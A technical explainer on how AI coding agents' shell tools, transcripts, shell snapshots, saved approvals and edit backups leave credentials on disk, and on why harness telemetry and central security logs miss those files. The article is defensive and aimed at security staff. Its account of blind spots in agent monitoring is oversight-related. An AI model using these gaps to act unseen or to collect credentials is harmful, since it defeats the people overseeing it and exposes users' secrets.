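# Secrets and outputs that AI agents' tools write to disk outside the logs

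## What does an agent's log record, and what does it miss?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and receiving the results as text. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on developers' own computers, where the most useful tool is usually the shell, the text interface for typing commands. The programs that an agent starts from the shell write files of their own, and some of those files contain secrets, which are values that grant access, such as passwords, API keys or login tokens. The record that a company's security staff would search after an incident often has no trace of these files.

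The reason is easiest to find by following a single action from the model to that record.

A language model only produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, runs commands for it. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. Suppose a developer asks how much cloud storage a project is using. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, the shell) and gives its arguments (the command to run). The harness checks the command against its permission rules and may prompt the developer for approval. It then starts the program and collects the text it prints and its exit code, a number that is zero if the program succeeded. The harness returns both to the model as the result of the tool call.

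The harness also keeps two kinds of records. One is the transcript, a saved copy of the session's prompts, replies, tool calls and results, which normally stays on the developer's machine. The other is a stream of short structured messages, or events, which is available only if somebody has set it up. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on top of Claude Code, the harness itself records each model request and tool execution and sends the records directly to a collector, a server that receives them. The collector can forward them to a central store, which in a large company is typically a SIEM (security information and event management system), the database where security staff run searches and set alarms. The route from the harness to that store is the main logging path.

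The gap in the log begins when the harness starts another program. The harness has the arguments it passed and, later, the text it got back. In between, the program can open files, write to them and contact servers through the operating system, and none of that passes through the harness. For example, if a program writes three files and prints "done", the harness receives only the printed text.

When Claude Code uses its separate tools for editing and writing files, the harness does the writing itself, so the file's path is among the tool call's arguments. Shell commands are the main way files get written without their paths appearing in the log. MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, can also cause this, since a server can keep files without including their paths in any result.

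A program that the agent starts could in principle report its own activity. But according to Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code, the harness does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so even a program with built-in telemetry will not report to the same collector unless someone configures it separately. With tracing on (an optional beta feature), Claude Code gives shell programs an identifier that links their records to the agent's. This helps only if a program is written to use the identifier, and its developers still choose what it reports.

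### One login, three logs

In an invented but ordinary example, an agent runs `cloud storage list`, which fails because the developer's login has expired. The model requests `cloud login --profile staging`, and the developer approves. The login program opens a browser page, where the developer confirms the login. The cloud provider then issues two secrets, an access token that works for eight hours and a longer-lived refresh token that the program can exchange for new access tokens. The program writes both to `~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json` so that the developer doesn't have to log in again for every command. It prints "Login successful." and exits with code zero. The agent repeats its first command, which reads the access token from the file and succeeds.

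By default, Claude Code records the login as an event with the tool's name (Bash, the shell), success "true", a duration of perhaps 9,400 milliseconds, an input size of 43 bytes and a result size of 18 bytes. An analyst cannot tell from this whether the command was a login or a directory listing. If an administrator has switched on tool details, the event also contains the command, so the analyst can see that a login took place. Turning on tracing and one more setting also captures the line "Login successful." No setting captures the path of the cache file, because the login program never printed it.

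Claude Code's `awsAuthRefresh` setting holds a "custom script that modifies the .aws directory", according to Anthropic's settings reference, which gives Amazon's `aws sso login` as the example. Users can learn from the documentation that files will change, but the event stream has no place to record which ones.

Codex would ask for approval before running the login. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's local sandbox by default blocks network access and limits writing to the workspace, which includes temporary folders. The login needs both the network and a folder outside the workspace. The log would then contain the approval and the result, but still not the file the login wrote.

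Two other logs cover the same few seconds. The operating system can keep an audit record of what programs do, and the cloud provider keeps a log of sign-ins and requests to its services. Side by side, they might contain this:

| | Harness log | Operating system's audit record | Cloud provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | Full text, if tool details are on | Program name and arguments | Nothing |
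| Who ran it | The developer's account and the agent session | A local user ID and a parent process | The developer's cloud account and network address |
| The login | "Success" | A process and its network connections | A sign-in and a new token |
| The cache file | Nothing | Path and time of the write, if a rule covers it | Nothing |
| The token's value | Nothing | Nothing | At most an identifier for it |
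| Why it happened | The developer's request, if prompt logging is on | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the middle column includes the file, but the record it describes is the least likely of the three to exist, because operating systems do not normally keep a searchable history of every file write. An administrator has to turn that on beforehand, through audit rules or system-call tracing. The provider's log would look much the same if the developer had typed the command by hand.

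*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) makes a similar distinction from the defender's side. Traditional security logs mostly record what happened (a process started, a file changed, a program tried to open a network connection), and defenders have to work out why. OpenAI's staff therefore use Codex logs as well. When the security software on a machine raises an alert, an AI triage agent looks through the Codex logs for the original request, the approvals and the tool results. This arrangement is sensible, but it starts with an alert, and a login tool writing to its usual cache folder is unlikely to trigger one because that is routine behavior.

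The cache file in the example is a side-channel artifact, meaning a file or other lasting trace that an agent's tools or harness create but the main logging path does not record. "Side channel" here means only that the file lies outside that path. The term is unrelated to side-channel attacks in cryptography, where an attacker works out a key from signals such as a computation's timing or power use. It also doesn't imply concealment, since most of these files are by-products of ordinary design. The login tool was probably written years before agents existed, and saving the token was the obvious way to spare people from logging in many times a day.

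Under this definition, whether a file counts as a side-channel artifact depends on the logging configuration. If an agent writes a file with Claude Code's own writing tool, the central log contains the file's path only when tool details are on, so turning them off makes the file a side-channel artifact.

### What leaves the machine by default

Coding agents often send no events to a company's collector by default. Claude Code sends them only after someone configures it to do so. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex's exporter is set to "none" by default, so Codex records events but doesn't send them. Codex does send anonymous usage metrics to OpenAI by default, but those omit the actual shell command and are of no use to a customer's security team. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the guide for its Gemini CLI coding agent, likewise gives "false" as the default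 for telemetry and for detailed traces.

Once a company turns export on, the contents differ from product to product:

- Claude Code sends the metadata from the login example. Prompts, replies, commands and other tool arguments each stay out until an administrator asks for them, and tool output needs tracing as well.
- Codex redacts prompts, but its tool-result event includes a snippet of the output along with the duration and success.
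- Gemini CLI was more generous in Google's documentation as of September 2025. The ordinary tool-call event included the arguments, and the prompt event included the prompt's text unless someone had turned that off.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop product from Anthropic, sends metadata only, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Administrators can switch on prompts and tool details.

These harnesses all export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data that leaves out most content by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight attributes for a tool execution. The operation's name is required and the tool's name is recommended, but the arguments and the result are both "Opt-In", with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. Under the conventions, software should also not capture model instructions, user messages or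 model outputs by default. The conventions still have the status "Development", so they may change, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository.

Logs record little by default for good reason. Turning on every logging option makes a log far more useful, but commands and their output can contain secrets, and a central log that copies them becomes another place to steal them from. Storage costs and privacy rules are also reasons to log less. Anthropic advises companies to enable tool details only if their log collector is approved to hold content as sensitive as the session itself. OpenAI advises keeping prompt text out of the log unless policy permits it, though the configuration it published for its own staff has prompt logging switched on.

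But turning on every option would not have captured the cache file. None of OpenTelemetry's eight attributes records the files a tool creates. They cover the operation, the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, any error, the arguments and the result, all of which are available without looking at the disk. Claude Code's most complete option exports the raw requests and responses between harness and model, including the whole conversation except the model's extended thinking, which the harness always redacts. The login program did not pass the token's path to the harness or the model, so the path is missing there too. One variant of this option adds files to the machine by writing the full bodies to a local folder. It puts only a reference to them in the event stream, so the company has to collect the folder separately.

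Even when logging is configured well, records can fail to reach the central log. If a developer runs Codex with network access off, its events cannot reach the collector. Cowork's exporter runs inside a virtual machine, and where a company restricts outgoing traffic, the system silently drops telemetry for any collector that isn't on the approved list. In Claude Code, a code repository's own settings file can turn off the export of events, unless the company's managed settings or one of a couple of other higher-priority sources sets that option. A gap in the central log may therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that its records never arrived.

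### The transcript on the laptop

The transcript is usually the fullest record of a session. Claude Code saves it under `~/.claude/projects` and by default deletes transcripts older than 30 days. Codex saves sessions under the folder set by `CODEX_HOME`, normally `~/.codex`. OpenAI's list of environment variables describes that folder as the root for configuration, login data, logs and sessions, so transcripts can be stored alongside the credentials the agent used.

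Still, a transcript that exists only on a laptop is outside the main logging path, so it is itself a side-channel artifact by the definition above. Security staff cannot search it from the central store, and it may be gone by the time they want it. If they have the laptop, they can match Claude Code's transcript entries to its exported events, because the two share certain identifiers. However, Anthropic warns that the transcript's format is internal and may change with any release.

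Collecting every transcript centrally would help answer many questions, but it would not reveal the cache file. Like the events, the transcript records what passes between the agent and the tool, not what the tool writes to disk. It contains the command and "Login successful.", and then the conversation moves on to storage.

### Who can read the cache file

In the example, the login program saved its tokens in plain text, so anyone who can open the file can copy and use them without a password or decryption key. Encrypting the laptop's disk protects the file if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but not while the developer is working, because the operating system then decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it.

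On Linux and macOS that permission depends mainly on the file's mode, a short code such as 0600. The last three digits apply in turn to the file's owner, to a group of users and to everybody else. Each digit is a sum, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for running the file as a program. A 6 therefore means reading and writing. (The leading zero covers special flags that don't matter here.) So:

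- Mode 0600 lets the owner read and write the file and gives nobody else any access.
- Mode 0644 lets the owner read and write it, and lets every other account on the machine read it.

Careful login tools use 0600. This matters a lot on a shared server, where 0644 would let any colleague with an account copy the token (unless the folder above the file keeps them out). It matters much less on a laptop with one user, because the operating system compares the program's user ID with the file owner's, regardless of which program it is. Everything the developer starts runs with the developer's ID, including the login tool, the text editor and its extensions, the installation script of a newly downloaded package, and any command from any agent. Each of them can normally read a 0600 file that belongs to the developer. Windows uses access lists instead of modes, with much the same result.

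A developer can limit what an agent can read by running it under a separate user account or in a container that does not include the home folder. A sandbox can also block reads, though the defaults OpenAI lists for Codex's local sandbox concern writes and network access. A container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with full access, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials.

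## Where do plaintext credential files come from?

The login tool in the earlier example saved its tokens to disk because a command-line program quits when its command finishes, and whatever it held in memory is lost. *How Azure CLI Manages Your Access Tokens* (2019), a walk-through of the command-line tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud, gives this as the reason that tool keeps its tokens on disk.

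Programs that keep running can hold their tokens in memory. In *Temporary credential caching*, a GitHub discussion of the Ruby library for AWS (Amazon Web Services), a developer explained that the library keeps credentials in memory and that Amazon's command-line tool is a special case. If the library wrote credentials to disk, Amazon's libraries for other languages would have to understand the same file, and two programs might try to change it at once. An agent that works through the shell uses the command-line tools, which leave credentials in files on disk.

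### How a cloud login becomes a file

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a user can take on for a limited time. Suppose a developer's configuration has a profile called `marketingadmin`, which names a role and points to a second profile, `user1`, whose access key never expires. AWS documents what happens when the developer, or an agent, runs `aws s3 ls --profile marketingadmin` to list some storage:

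1. The tool looks up the long-lived key in the `user1` profile.
2. It uses that key to send a request called AssumeRole to AWS's Security Token Service.
3. The service checks that `user1` may take on the role and that the role accepts `user1`. It then returns a temporary set of keys with an expiry time.
4. The tool stores the set in `~/.aws/cli/cache` and uses it to list the storage.
5. Later commands with the same profile read the cached keys and skip the exchange. When the keys expire, the tool requests new ones.

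The long-lived key stays in its own file, so after one command the disk holds two working secrets. If the company requires a one-time code for the role, the tool prompts for it during the exchange. AWS checks that code before it issues the keys, so commands that read the cached keys don't need one, and neither does anyone who copies them.

A company can avoid the long-lived key by having developers log in through a browser, but the tools then cache the tokens from that login. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft document these locations and lifetimes:

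| Command | Where the tool writes | Form | How long the contents work |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws` with a role profile | `~/.aws/cli/cache` | JSON | Until the role's keys expire |
| `aws sso login` | `~/.aws/sso/cache` | JSON | Access token: an hour, renewable until the session ends (at most 90 days) |
| `aws login` | `~/.aws/login/cache` | JSON | Keys: 15 minutes, renewable for up to 12 hours |
| `gcloud auth application-default login` | `~/.config/gcloud/application_default_credentials.json` | Plaintext JSON | Refresh token: until it expires or somebody revokes it. Access tokens: an hour by default |
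| `az login` | `~/.azure` | Plaintext on Linux and macOS, encrypted on Windows | Access token: a short period, renewable with a refresh token |

With `aws sso login`, which uses Amazon's single sign-on, the refresh token can be exchanged for access tokens, and an access token for the role keys that most AWS services accept. AWS's programming libraries can also read the cache file, so one login serves many programs. AWS re:Post's *How do I use the AWS CLI to get temporary credentials*, a support article, directs users to the token in the file. The article gives the token's lifetime as eight hours, while the developer guide gives one hour. The file's `expiresAt` field holds the actual expiry time.

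The newer `aws login`, which AWS announced in November 2025, works with the usual sign-in to Amazon's web console. Its keys last only 15 minutes, but according to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, the JSON file that stores them also holds the refresh token, so a copy of the file may stay useful for much longer than the keys. An agent may well run this command. skills.sh's *signing-in-to-aws*, a skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task), requires the agent to ask the user for confirmation and then run `aws login` itself in the user's local shell.

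Google's `gcloud` tool has two separate logins. The one in the table is for programs that the developer writes or runs, and the other is for `gcloud`'s own commands. Each has its own revocation command, so a developer who has used both logins has to revoke them separately. How long the refresh tokens last depends partly on the customer's settings. By default, new customers must log in again after 16 hours, but organizations that joined before 2023 may never have to.

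A tool can store the same credential in more than one place. As of 2020, `gcloud` kept its own login in a small private database and also wrote a cleartext copy, `adc.json`, for older software, according to *Google Cloud Application default credentials vs your personal gcloud credentials* (2020). When a developer uses a downloaded key file to activate a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, `gcloud` also stores the key in its own configuration, Google Cloud warns. The key doesn't expire by itself, and deleting the download leaves the second copy in place.

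Claude Code can start a Google login without the model initiating it. Its `gcpAuthRefresh` setting specifies a command that Claude Code runs when the Google credentials expire or fail to load. Anthropic's example is the `gcloud` command in the table.

Microsoft's tool encrypts its cache only on Windows. In 2023, a developer, glyph, pointed out in *Enable token encryption on macOS* that the tool already had a setting to move the tokens into the Mac's Keychain, but it was off by default and missing from the list of configuration options. Microsoft also offers the Azure Identity library, which developers build into their own programs. If a program turns on the library's disk cache, the library encrypts it on all three operating systems unless the developer explicitly allows plaintext. The plaintext files on Macs therefore seem to come from Microsoft's choice of default, since it had the means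 to encrypt them.

### Agents' own logins

The harness needs a login too, because the model it calls usually runs on the vendor's servers. OpenAI's *Authentication* says Codex can cache this login in a plaintext file, `~/.codex/auth.json`, or in the operating system's credential store. A setting determines which one Codex uses, and its `auto` value selects the credential store if there is one and the file otherwise. OpenAI advises users to treat the file like a password.

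If a machine has no browser for the login, one of OpenAI's fallback methods is to log in on another machine and copy `auth.json` over. One of its suggested commands sends the contents over SSH into a new file on the remote machine. The command doesn't set the file's permissions, so the file gets that machine's default, commonly 0644, and other accounts on a server may be able to read the token.

Claude Code's storage depends on the operating system, according to Anthropic:

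- On macOS it uses the Keychain, the system's encrypted store. If the Keychain rejects the write, for example because it is locked during an SSH session, Claude Code writes the login to `~/.claude/.credentials.json` with mode 0600.
- On Linux it always uses that file, with the same mode.
- On Windows it writes a file of the same name under the user's profile folder and relies on the folder's access list, which by default admits only that user.

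An administrator who assumes that every Mac uses the Keychain will miss the fallback files. A newer way of signing in to Anthropic's developer console without an API key stores the login as a profile in a different folder, by default `~/.config/anthropic` on macOS and Linux.

The credentials file can also hold tokens for services other than Anthropic's. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that after logging in to several remote MCP servers with Claude Code 2.1.257 on Linux, its author found the access tokens for those servers in the same 0600 file. SecretSpec wants Anthropic to adopt its storage software, but anyone with a Linux machine can repeat the check.

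Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reports that Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets developers run Linux inside Windows, presents Windows files with mode 0777 by default. A credentials file that Windows restricts to one user is then open to every account on the Linux side.

On a Mac, other programs can still read the tokens in the Keychain. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), the security firm Silverfort found that Claude Code creates its Keychain item with a standard macOS tool and sets no further restriction. Any program the developer runs can use the same tool to read the tokens, and macOS won't ask for a password. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, restricts its item so that macOS does ask for a password when another program tries to read it.

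Anthropic closed Silverfort's report as informative, reasoning that a program running as the user is already trusted and could capture the token anyway. It is still tracking a tighter setting as an extra layer of defense. Anthropic's reasoning is right for malicious software that stays on the machine, but a prompt would stop an installation script that runs once and takes what it can find. Such scripts are a common way to steal credentials.

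NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, no longer writes new plaintext credential files. It now passes new credentials to a gateway, which stores them and adds them to outgoing requests. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes the file NemoClaw used to write, `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, a plaintext file with mode 0600 in a folder that only its owner could open. NemoClaw did not write the file if the home folder was an obviously unsafe location such as `/tmp`.

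Old files can remain after the change. Setup removes an entry from the file only after verifying that the gateway has it. According to NVIDIA, rebuilding an installation does not delete the file, so users may need to run setup again. NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys*, last updated in June 2026, describes only the old file.

### Why developers choose files

macOS, Windows and most Linux desktops have a credential store, and some companies have begun to use it by default. The command-line tool of the hosting service Heroku (2026) switched to it in July 2026. Cloudflare (2026) added encrypted storage to its Wrangler tool in June but kept the plaintext file as the default. There are practical reasons for hesitating.

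Many servers have no credential store, or have one that nobody is there to unlock, so tools that prefer the store often keep a file as a fallback. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* describes this fallback for its `gcx` tool, which can write a 0600 file and prints a warning when it does. Codex has a similar fallback file for MCP logins, called `.credentials.json`. A copy of the developers' notes from OpenAI cites consistency with other coding agents as one justification, so the convention persists partly because other agents already follow it.

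Unattended jobs need a login that works without a person. For automated build and test machines, OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* requires users who keep their login in the system's credential store to switch to a file, `auth.json`, first. If the tokens are more than about eight days old, Codex renews them during a run and writes the new ones back to the file. On a machine that is wiped after each job, the job has to save the updated file somewhere secure and restore it for the next run, because the login may fail with an old copy. OpenAI recommends an API key for most automation and describes this method for cases that need a person's Codex account.

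Files are also an easy way for programs to share a login. Google's client libraries all look for the same JSON file, and Codex's command-line tool and editor extension share one cached login. A credential store can restrict each secret to one program, as Claude Desktop does, but that makes it harder for several programs to share the secret.

### API keys for MCP servers

An MCP server that connects an agent to an outside service needs credentials for that service. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported that many servers relied on long-term API keys stored in plaintext. The protocol had added support for OAuth only the month before. OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with your browser" flows, can give a server short-lived tokens with limited permissions. But many services didn't support it, so users had to supply keys themselves.

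The keys were usually in the configuration file of the application that starts the server. Trail of Bits, a security firm, saw this with the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps. It also found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS had mode 0644, and concluded that any user on the system could read it. That probably overstates the risk from other accounts, because macOS normally blocks them from the Library folder that contains the file. Programs that the developer runs can still read it.

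The firm's most instructive example is a community-made server for Figma, a design tool. The server saved a Figma token in the user's home folder with `fs.writeFileSync`, a standard Node.js function. By default, that function requests mode 0666, which lets every account read and write the file.

The final mode also depends on the umask, a setting that removes permissions from newly created files. A common value is 022, which removes the write permission (2) from the group and from everybody else. The request for 0666 then produces 0644, and every account can still read the token. A umask of 077 produces 0600. A umask of 000 leaves the file at 0666, so another user could replace the token as well as read it. Trail of Bits notes that the victim might then save confidential designs to an attacker's account without noticing. A developer can expose the token by accident, because leaving out one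 optional argument is enough.

Much of this was still true a year later, when Netwrix, another security company, examined 14 AI tools in May 2026. It found Claude Desktop's configuration still in plaintext, often with mode 0644. The coding assistant Continue.dev also kept API keys in plaintext unless the user replaced them with references to environment variables. Cline, an extension for the VS Code editor, also left its MCP settings unencrypted, and according to Netwrix, the editor's sync feature uploads them to GitHub. Netwrix promotes its own scanner for such files, so its "critical" ratings warrant some caution, but the file locations and modes are easy to check.

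Storage has improved more for credentials from browser logins than for keys that users paste. Claude Code stores tokens for remote MCP servers in the Mac's Keychain or a 0600 file, and Codex lets users choose the system's credential store. A pasted key stays wherever the user put it, often in the same file as keys for several other services.

### Temporary files from scripts and agents

Scripts also create credential files, sometimes because official instructions call for one. The AWS re:Post instructions for requesting role credentials directly include saving the output to a text file. For company logins that use SAML, users also paste the login response into a file called `samlresponse.log`. An agent that follows these steps leaves files that no login tool will renew or remove.

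Agents also have a reason to write such files, because many harnesses run each shell command in a new process, and a variable set in one command is gone by the next. Saving the value in a file is the easy solution to this problem, which the Azure tool also has.

If a script on a shared machine always writes its token to the same path, such as `/tmp/token.json`, another user can create that file first, and the script may then write the token into a file that user owns. Modern Linux systems block some versions of this attack. The `mktemp` command avoids it by choosing an unpredictable name and creating the file with mode 0600 from the start.

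Another mistake is to set the permissions too late. A script may write the secret and then run `chmod 600`, which leaves the file with its default mode in between. That gap can be as short as a few milliseconds, but a program that opens the file during it can keep reading after the change, because the operating system checks permissions only when the file is opened. OpenAI's script for build machines also writes `auth.json` before changing its mode. It is safe because an earlier line gives the folder mode 0700, which keeps other accounts from reaching anything inside. An agent that copied only the last two lines would lose that protection.

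Clean-up usually comes at the end of a script, so a credential file may be left behind if an earlier command fails or the harness stops a command that has run too long. Shell scripts can register a clean-up step that runs whenever they exit, except after a forced kill or a power failure. An agent may also plan to delete the file in a later tool call, but the session may end first.

### Is a 0600 file harmless after deletion?

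*Protecting secrets*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, presents students with the claim that a mode-0600 temporary file is harmless if the script deletes it afterwards. The claim is partly right, since mode 0600 keeps out other accounts and deletion limits how long the file can be read. But if an agent writes an API key to such a file, runs a 30-second build and then deletes the file, the key is readable from the agent's own account throughout the build.

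During those 30 seconds, any third-party code in the build can read the key, because it runs as the same user. Even tools made to protect secrets can have this problem. SOPS, which keeps secrets encrypted in code repositories, writes a plaintext file with 0600 permissions to a private temporary folder while someone edits them. The editor may also save its own recovery copy.

A backup program or synced folder may upload the file containing the key before the script deletes it. A disk snapshot taken before the deletion still contains the file. A container image has a layer for each build step that changes files, and deleting a file in a later step only hides the copy in the earlier layer. Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a key that the user has removed from a configuration file may remain in a backup for a while.

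Deleting a key from disk also doesn't revoke it with the issuer, so the key still works. The Texas slides therefore put revoking a leaked key before searching for copies of it. Some logout commands also act at the issuer. According to the security company Red Canary, `aws sso logout` removes the cached file and ends the user's sign-in session at AWS.

The remaining danger depends mostly on how long the secret stays valid. A 15-minute AWS key in last night's backup is useless by morning, provided the file held no refresh token. An API key with no expiry date works from that backup until somebody revokes it. The claim is therefore roughly true of a short-lived key on a machine with one user who trusts everything running there, but false for the long-lived keys that MCP servers and service accounts often use.

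## Which of the agent's own records copy secrets?

A harness saves files so that a developer can do things like resume a session or undo an edit, and those files include whatever secrets the session contained. Unlike the token caches that login tools create, they weren't designed to store credentials, so they tend to lack even basic features such as an expiry time for each secret or a logout command that removes it.

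Suppose a developer's project has a file called `.env`, a common place for a program's settings, with the line `STAGING_PASSWORD=plum-kettle-42`. The staging server (a test copy of the product) has stopped responding, and the developer asks an agent to find out why.

### Transcripts and prompt histories

The agent will probably start by reading the project's settings, including `.env`. The transcript includes tool results, so it will contain a copy of any password in `.env`, and deleting `.env` doesn't remove that copy.

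Anthropic warns users about this case and about commands that print a credential. Claude Code doesn't encrypt the transcript, and it saves the password there even if the agent never uses it or mentions it in a reply. The transcript also includes text that the developer pastes.

One session can also leave several transcripts, so a developer who deletes the obvious one may miss the others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores the conversations of subagents (agents that each take on part of the job) in a separate folder. It also sometimes keeps an earlier version of a transcript under a longer file name instead of overwriting it, and those versions don't appear in the menu of past sessions.

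The 30-day limit on transcripts has exceptions. By default, Claude Code keeps transcripts of any age if the user started or most recently continued the session in Claude Desktop or Cowork. It also pauses the clean-up when it can't safely determine how long to keep files, for example because a misplaced comma prevents it from parsing a settings file. This is a reasonable precaution against deleting somebody's work, but it can leave old secrets on the disk. Since Claude Code does the deleting itself, transcripts presumably also stay on machines where nobody runs it anymore.

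Claude Code also saves every prompt the user types to `~/.claude/history.jsonl`, separate from the transcript, with the time and the project's path, so that the user can recall it with the up-arrow key. The 30-day clean-up normally skips this file. If the developer had typed "the staging password is plum-kettle-42", the clean-up would delete the copy in the transcript, but the copy in the history would stay until somebody deleted it.

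Codex has a file of the same name, `~/.codex/history.jsonl`. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting that controls whether Codex saves session transcripts there, and in OpenAI's example configuration the default is to save everything. The file keeps growing unless the user sets a maximum size, in which case Codex drops the oldest entries first. With a five-megabyte limit, a secret might stay in the file for a few weeks if the developer uses Codex heavily, or for years if they use it occasionally.

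Gemini CLI records at least as much. According to Google's *Session management*, it saves the prompts and replies, the inputs and outputs of every tool, and summaries of the model's reasoning when available. The files are in `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/`, where the hash identifies the project by its folder. Despite the name `tmp`, operating systems don't normally clear this folder at restart, because it is in the user's home directory. Gemini CLI deletes sessions after 30 days by default, along with their plans, tool outputs and activity logs. Deleting these related files is fairly recent. The developer jerop (2026) proposed it in March so that plans and task lists would no longer remain after their session was deleted.

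GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps session data in raw text files and a database, and GitHub says that both stay on the user's machine. Copilot can use the database to answer questions about past sessions. If an answer repeated the password, the record of the current session would contain a new copy.

### The Codex shell snapshot

Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, partly to keep the keys out of their code. These variables are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. The shell usually sets them from a startup file such as `.zshrc`, which also defines aliases (short names for longer commands) and functions. An agent that runs each command in a new shell has to load the variables, aliases and functions every time.

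Codex's shell snapshot avoids repeating the full shell setup for every command. According to OpenAI's description of the original change, it was meant to capture the developer's interactive shell environment once, store it in a file, and load only that file before each command. The change also fixed a bug in how Codex started Bash, which skipped one of the startup files and left variables missing. Copying the variables was therefore part of the purpose, but some of them contain secrets.

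Vaughan's *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* describes what happened in the version that users complained about in July 2026:

1. When a session began, Codex ran the developer's startup file.
2. It ran `export -p`, a shell command that prints every exported variable with its value.
3. It left out two variables, `PWD` and `OLDPWD`, which hold the current and previous folders.
4. It wrote the rest in plain text to a file under `~/.codex/shell_snapshots/`.
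5. It loaded that file before running the agent's commands.

GitHub issue 30971, from July 3, documented the problem, and issue 32327, from July 11, included a patch. Codex already had a filter for the variables it passes to the programs it starts, but according to Vaughan the snapshot code didn't use it. The patch would leave out of the snapshot a list of well-known variables and any others whose names fit a pattern such as `*_TOKEN` or `*_PASSWORD`.

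Such a filter checks only variable names. It would catch `STAGING_PASSWORD`, but not the same password in a variable called `STAGING_LOGIN`. `DATABASE_URL` is a common problem because a database address often contains a password, which the variable's name doesn't indicate. The patch presumably lists that variable by name for this reason, but it can't list the names that each company makes up.

Issue 30971 also reported that Codex could trigger Touch ID prompts on Macs as it started. Some startup files call a password manager, and creating the snapshot ran those lines too. If the developer's `.zshrc` fetches the staging password from 1Password and exports it as a variable, approving the prompt would let the snapshot write the password to disk, which the developer was trying to avoid.

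OpenAI has dealt with one part of this problem. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), which lists an OpenAI developer's code changes, includes one from October 15 that covers commands Codex runs on remote machines with the Zsh shell. Codex now replaces credentials with placeholders before it loads the snapshot, and a proxy puts the real ones into requests to the right destinations. If a snapshot can't safely work this way, Codex issues a warning and uses the real credentials. The change's description doesn't make clear whether the real credentials reach the disk before Codex replaces them.

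A further change, on November 17, reorganized how Codex captures and loads snapshots, so the feature was still in use then. Neither change added the general filter proposed in issue 32327. It is safest to assume that snapshots of local sessions can contain secrets until a release note or the folder's contents show otherwise.

Claude Code also takes a shell snapshot, but a narrower one. Anthropic says it contains aliases, functions and shell options, and doesn't mention variables. An alias can still contain a password, for example in a developer's shortcut for logging in to a database. Claude Code deletes the snapshot when it exits normally, and the 30-day clean-up deletes any left behind by a crash.

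### How an approval saves a password

Back at the staging server, the agent has read the password and wants to check that the server still accepts it. It requests this command:

```
curl -u deploy:plum-kettle-42 https://staging.example.com/health
```

The `curl` program fetches a web address, and `-u` gives it a username and password. Claude Code prompts for approval. The developer expects the same prompt all afternoon, so they choose "Yes, and don't ask again".

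Claude Code then saves the approval as an allow rule in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`, as Anthropic documents. The security company Lakera found that the rule contains the exact command, so the file would now look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(curl -u deploy:plum-kettle-42 https://staging.example.com/health)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The harness stores the command's text because that is the simplest way to recognize the command next time. Lakera describes the same thing happening with an access token in a request header, or with a key set at the start of the command, as in `API_KEY=abc123`. The secret is copied only when it appears in the command itself. If the agent had written `$STAGING_PASSWORD`, the rule would contain the variable's name instead of the password.

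The rule has no expiry date, and changing the password doesn't remove it. Because the rule matches only the old command, the agent's first attempt with the new password brings up another prompt. If the developer gives the same answer, the file then holds two rules, one with each password. A token cache, by contrast, usually replaces the old token with the new one.

If a repository has no ignore rule for the file when Claude Code first saves it there, Claude Code adds one to the user's global list of files for git to leave out of commits. The file can still be exposed when the project folder is copied in other ways. npm builds JavaScript packages from the project folder under its own exclusion rules, and Lakera found credentials in copies of this file inside packages published to the npm registry. Copying the whole folder into a container image or a zip file for a colleague would also copy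 the file and any credentials in it.

The file is also easy to overlook because its location varies. If the developer starts Claude Code in a subfolder of a git repository, current versions normally put the file at the repository's root. Versions before 2.1.211 put it in the subfolder. Newer versions still read an old file they find there, so one project can have two.

The command is also in the transcript, and in the central log if tool details are on. Claude Code's `claude purge` command deletes a project's transcripts, its memory files and its lines in the prompt history, but not the saved approvals.

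### Long outputs, edit backups and debug dumps

Claude Code moves large tool outputs out of the transcript into separate files in the session's `tool-results` folder. If the agent runs a project's tests and they print 20,000 lines, including all the environment variables, a password in those variables may be in one of these files but not in the transcript, so a search of only the transcripts would miss it. Codex has a setting that limits how much of each tool output it stores in its history, which may leave less on the disk.

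When Claude Code removes a secret from a file, it leaves a backup that contains the secret. Before changing a file, it saves a copy under `~/.claude/file-history/` so that the user can undo the edit. Suppose the agent also finds the password written directly into `deploy.py`, and the developer tells it to use the variable instead. The new `deploy.py` no longer contains the password, but the backup does. Claude Code keeps backups for the 100 most recent checkpoints, which are the points a user can return to, and discards older ones except for the first copy of each file. Here the first copy contains the password, so it stays until the 30-day clean-up.

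Gemini CLI can make backups of this kind, but the feature is off by default. Google says that when a user turns it on, Gemini CLI saves a snapshot of the project in a separate git repository and saves the conversation and the tool call in a JSON file. The snapshot could contain a password from the code, and the JSON file could contain one from the conversation.

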